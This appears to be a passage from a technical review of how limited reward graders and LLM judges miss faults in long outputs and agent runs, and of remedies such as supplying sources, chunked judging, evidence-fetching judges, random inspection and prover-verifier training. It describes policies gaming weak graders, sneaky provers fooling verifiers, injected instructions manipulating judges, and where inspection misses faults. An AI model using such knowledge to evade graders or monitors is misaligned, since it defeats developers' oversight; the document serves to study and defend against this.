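If tests show that a grader's limit is distorting training, a developer can give the grader more of the material, check random parts of it, or train the policy to write outputs that are easier to check. Correcting for length bias, or for the grader's assumptions about missing parts, can make better use of the evidence the grader has but doesn't add any.

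### Supplying the missing source

*LongReward* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) compared training with a grader that receives the source document to training with one that doesn't. The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B, with questions about documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The models wrote several answers to each question, a grader picked out good and bad ones, and the models then trained on these pairs with DPO.

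One grader was a reward model with a short context window, which received only the question and the answer. The other was a larger language model that scored four qualities from 0 to 10 and averaged the scores. It judged helpfulness and logic without the document. For faithfulness, it split the answer into statements and checked each one against the five most relevant 128-token passages. For completeness, it extracted everything relevant to the question from each 4,096-token piece of the document, then checked whether the answer covered it.

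The table shows the models' scores out of 100 on tests with long documents, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model and test | Before this training | Grader without the document | Grader with the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, average of four tests | 55.0 | 56.2 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, questions on one document | 66.1 | 65.0 | 67.8 |
| GLM-4 9B, average of four tests | 56.6 | 59.9 | 62.1 |
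| GLM-4 9B, questions on one document | 68.4 | 67.5 | 71.9 |

Training with the grader that lacked the document still raised the average scores, so a limited grader can be useful. The models' scores on single-document questions fell by about a point, which could be chance. The two graders also differed in size and instructions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of giving a grader the document.

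A comparison with human preferences on 464 pairs of answers comes closer to doing so. The reward model without the document agreed with people on 58.3% of pairs, and the four-part judge agreed on 66.2%. Dropping either the faithfulness or the completeness score reduced the judge's agreement to 57.8%, so its advantage depended on both scores that used the document. But when the same language model received the document and both answers in a single prompt, it agreed with people on 57.1% of pairs. Giving a 2024 judge the document wasn't enough, although stronger recent judges may need less help.

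Training also made the answers longer. Llama's answers went from about 22 factual claims to 33. The share of claims that the document supported rose from 91.9% to 92.9%, but the number of unsupported claims per answer also rose, from about 1.8 to 2.3. A developer should therefore track the number of false claims as well as their share. The method also takes a lot of compute, because each question requires tens of model calls.

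Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *MAVEN*, found a way to reward the use of a long document without a grader that reads all of it. The policy builds a short list of evidence from the document before it answers. A small fixed model then measures how hard the known correct answer is to predict, ℓ, with and without the evidence E:

V(E) = (ℓ(no evidence) − ℓ(E)) / ℓ(no evidence)

If the evidence lowers ℓ from 2.0 to 0.5, its value V is 0.75. The policy earns reward for adding a passage that raises V or dropping one that lowers it. Some passages are useful only together, so the method also gives credit at the end for each passage whose removal would lower V.

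On LongBench v2, a test with long documents, models trained this way scored 4.6 to 5.3 points higher than models rewarded only for correct final answers, and 3.2 to 4.0 points higher than the best alternative, which included rewards for finding the right passages. The method needs a known answer for every training question. Anyone using it should also check that quotations appear in the document, because an invented sentence containing the answer would also make the answer easier to predict.

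### Judging in pieces

When an output is too long to judge in one reading, software can split it, have a judge score each piece, and combine the scores. The judge then reads everything but can't compare passages from different pieces.

Suppose a report states the number of patients in a trial on page 3 and uses that number in a calculation on page 40. Each page could have 412 or 214. Let f be the judge's score for the piece with page 3 and h its score for the piece with page 40, and add the two. The two consistent versions of the report earn a combined total of

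f(412) + h(412) + f(214) + h(214)

and the two contradictory versions earn

f(412) + h(214) + f(214) + h(412).

Both totals contain the same four terms, so on average the contradictory reports score as well as the consistent ones, however good the judge is at reading each piece. To catch the contradiction, the software has to pass the number itself from one piece to the next, or pass both numbers to a final judge.

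The CodeArts Model Team describes a method for agent runs that passes some information along in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026). The method, called STITCH, usually ends a piece after a tool has returned its result, so that the judge sees each action with its outcome. If a piece reaches its maximum length first, the software splits it anyway. For each piece B_k, the judge also receives m_{k−1}, a running summary of the earlier pieces:

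(S_k, m_k) = f(B_k, m_{k−1})

S_k is a list of the sub-tasks in the piece, each with a description and a score from 1 to 10, and m_k is the updated summary. A final call judges the whole run using only these descriptions and scores.

Suppose an agent reads at step 12 that it must not change a settings file, then changes the file at step 180. At step 180, the judge can recognise the violation only if the running summary still contains the rule. If each update has a 90% chance of keeping the rule, the chance that it survives ten updates is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The final call can catch the violation only if the descriptions mention both the rule and the change. It would be safer for the software to keep a list of rules and important figures and copy it unchanged into every call, though someone has to decide what goes on it.

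The team used STITCH to select training examples, not to produce rewards during reinforcement learning. A 30-billion-parameter coding model solved 26.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified before training, 34.4% after training on examples from a simpler selection method, and 43.4% after training on STITCH's. For two much larger models, the simpler method lowered scores by 1 to 2 points, while STITCH raised them by about 2. But STITCH also screens runs with a statistical model and trains only on the parts it rates as valuable, so these gains don't show how accurately it judges runs in pieces.

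### Judges that fetch evidence

An ordinary LLM judge works only from the material in its prompt. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with judges that can open files, run code or search the web to check an answer before reaching a verdict. Some follow a fixed sequence of checks, while others use each result to decide what to check next. If an agent claims to have saved a spreadsheet, for example, the judge can open the spreadsheet instead of relying on the log.

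*Mind2Web 2* (2025) uses judges of this kind to score AI systems that search the web and write answers with citations. Each of its 130 tasks has its own judge, a script that extracts the answer's claims and links and has a language model compare the claims with the linked pages. The script combines the results in a tree of checks, with 50 nodes on average and 603 in the largest. If an answer fails an essential check, the whole branch scores zero, while other checks earn partial credit.

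To test the judges, a person repeated 720 of these checks on 30 answers and disagreed with the judges on 35. A second reviewer found that 27 of the disagreements were the person's mistakes and one came from conflicting sources. The other seven were the judges' errors, which gives an accuracy of 99%. This is probably slightly too high, because the second reviewer looked only at disagreements and would have missed errors that the person and the judges shared. Because training uses the score of the whole answer, the seven errors could also affect the scores of up to seven of the 30 answers.

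In four of the seven errors, the judge opened the right web page, but its software didn't retrieve the collapsed section containing the text that supported the claim.

To reach this accuracy, people spent at least 1,000 hours building the tasks and judges, or nearly eight hours per task. The project keeps the judges for 120 tasks private, partly to stop anyone from using them as reward models.

Fetching evidence doesn't guarantee better verdicts. You et al. compared five judges that carry out checks with three reward models that reason from a fixed input. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer from a pair, the best judge that carried out checks scored 66.7% and the best fixed-input model 67.7%. The other four checking judges scored below 52%. The underlying models differed, and You et al. note that fixed pairs of answers only partly test the ability to find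 evidence. The result is still a reason to measure a new judge's performance before adopting its extra steps.

The judge's choice of what to open also limits its view. If it opens only the pages that the policy cites, the policy effectively chooses the evidence and can leave out a page that contradicts its claim. If it opens only the files mentioned in an agent's closing message, it will miss any other file the agent deleted. A developer can reduce this problem by having software list every changed file and by making the judge open some items at random.

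You et al. also warn that a judge may check the wrong claim, find weak evidence or misread a tool's result. A web page or file can also contain instructions that manipulate the judge. Training can reinforce any of these errors.

### The arithmetic of random inspection

Reading every output in full may cost too much, especially with human graders. Suppose an output has 100,000 tokens and the grader can read 32,000 of them. If it always reads the first 32,000, its chance of seeing a fault at token 60,000 is zero. If software instead picks four random windows of 8,000 tokens after the policy has finished, each window has an 8% chance of covering that point. The chance that at least one does is

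q = 1 − (1 − 0.08)⁴ = 28%.

This assumes that windows can overlap and that a window reaching the end of the text continues from the beginning. Preventing overlap raises the chance to 32%. However, with random windows the grader misses most faults in the opening, which it used to read every time. As a compromise, it could always read the first 8,000 tokens and choose three random windows from the rest, which gives a 24% chance of covering any given later point.

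Random checks can discourage a shortcut even though most instances go unseen. Suppose a shortcut raises the policy's reward by g, and the grader subtracts P whenever it finds the shortcut. The average benefit is then g − qP, which is negative if

P > g / q = g / 0.28, or about 3.5g.

If the policy also loses the original gain when the grader finds the shortcut, a penalty above about 2.5g is enough. The policy needs no information about the inspections, because training responds to the average reward.

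The threshold also depends on how well the grader reads. If it recognises only 70% of the faults that a window covers, the overall chance of detection falls to 20% and the penalty has to exceed 5g. False alarms limit how large a penalty can reasonably be. If the grader wrongly finds a fault in 5% of honest outputs, a penalty of 5g lowers their average reward by 0.25g. In GRPO, a large penalty for one output also raises the group's standard deviation, which shrinks the differences among the other outputs' advantages.

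Random windows work best against faults that appear in many places. If an output has five faults, spaced so that no window can cover two, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87%. They work much worse when the grader has to compare two distant passages, as with the patient numbers above. The chance that the four windows cover both pages is

1 − 2 × 0.92⁴ + 0.84⁴ = 6.5%.

Random inspection suits problems such as invented quotations or skipped tests, where one passage can reveal the fault. Catching a single serious act in an agent run, such as deleting a user's files, requires checking every step, because a 72% chance of missing it is too high.

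### Training a policy to write for a weaker checker

A developer can also leave the grader weak and train the policy to produce work that the grader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems. They use "legibility" to mean how easily someone can check whether a solution is right.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI first trained a model only to get correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem several ways in the same solution, and later its text became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and they became slower and less accurate as this training went on. They made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

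The alternative method uses a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. Training the verifier's starting model had taken about a thousandth as much computing power as training the prover's. In each round, the verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover then trains in two roles. As the "helpful" prover, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as the "sneaky" prover, it should write incorrect solutions that do. If v′ is the verifier's score minus the average for that problem and role, the prover's reward is

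- v′ if v′ is positive and the solution's correctness fits the role
- −v′ if v′ is positive and its correctness doesn't fit the role
- −1 if v′ is zero or negative.

The next round adds the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training data, so earlier tricks work less well. The helpful prover is rewarded for writing solutions that the improved verifier can recognise as correct.

By the end of training, the helpful prover was much more accurate than the starting model, and contractors could judge its solutions as well as the starting model's. OpenAI reports that the method achieved about half the accuracy gain of training on correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 60% with this method and 80% with training on correctness alone.

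This is the best case for deliberately keeping a grader limited, but the limit alone wasn't enough. Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, which is closer to ordinary training with a reward model. They found no significant improvement in people's ability to judge the solutions, although that comparison came from a pilot study with design flaws. The successful version used known answers, so a prover in the helpful role couldn't do well with a convincing but wrong solution. This probably explains much of the contrast with Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, where a policy trained for a limited grader became better at misleading people.

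The verifier's size also mattered. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. With one as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. Their verifier was limited in ability, not in how much it could read, so applying the result to a verifier with a short context window is an extrapolation.

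Later work has tried to avoid the loss of accuracy. Kim and Lee trained one model to solve problems and a second, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%, while a single model trained similarly to Kirchner and colleagues' prover got 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the single model may have done badly partly because it had no separate space to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator's answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time, but that doesn't show that the rewritten explanation reflects how the solver reached its answer.

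In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead made a model share its work during training with a weaker partner, a frozen copy of the starting model. A coin flip decided which of the two wrote each word, and the trained model earned a reward when the joint solution was correct. The researchers didn't switch at the end of each sentence because the trained model could have kept control by never ending a sentence.

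The resulting model was about as accurate on its own as an ordinarily trained one. When it took turns with the weaker model writing reasoning steps, it kept 99.8% of its solo score, compared with 94.3% for the ordinarily trained model. That suggests its reasoning was easier for the weaker model to continue. Jiao and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the weaker model understood the reasoning. It also doesn't prove that a person would.

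Without such training, more capable models may not become easier to check. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they then reached the right answer. Across 12 open models, the more accurate ones tended to write reasoning that helped less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model ranked eleventh for how much its reasoning helped, although another of the most accurate ranked first. Scores from open reward models didn't track how much the reasoning helped, so training on those scores may not make it more helpful.

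A reader can still misjudge legible work. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that research on checking model outputs often assumes the checker is always right, and it models a reviewer who can make mistakes. A developer who trains for legibility should therefore measure both whether the small verifier accepts the outputs and how accurately people judge them, as Kirchner and colleagues did.

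### Which remedy to try first

The right starting point depends on what the grader is missing.

| What the grader lacks | First remedy | Main cost | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source document | Send it, or retrieve passages for each claim | Longer inputs or many more calls | The search misses the decisive passage |
| Text after a fixed cut | Widen the window if the grader stays accurate at that length; otherwise read random windows | More computation, or noisier scores | Rare faults go unseen |
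| The middle of an agent run | Judge the run in pieces, splitting after tool results | One call per piece | Summaries lose details |
| A comparison between distant passages | Copy a list of key figures and rules into every call | Someone has to choose what to list | The contradiction involves something not on the list |
| The real state of files, programs or websites | Run tests, or use a judge that opens them | Time, and secure access for the judge | The judge opens the wrong item |
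| Use of text that already fits its window | Judge shorter pieces, or retrain the grader as in LongRM | More calls, or new training data | The grader does worse on other inputs |
| Small details in an image | Send some areas at full resolution, including random ones | More image tokens | The flaw is outside the chosen areas |
| Motion or the order of events in a video | Send more frames in order, and train the grader on timing errors | More computation and new training data | The grader ignores the order |
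| The ability to follow a correct solution | Train a separate translator with a small verifier | Known answers and extra training | The explanation convinces the verifier but not people |
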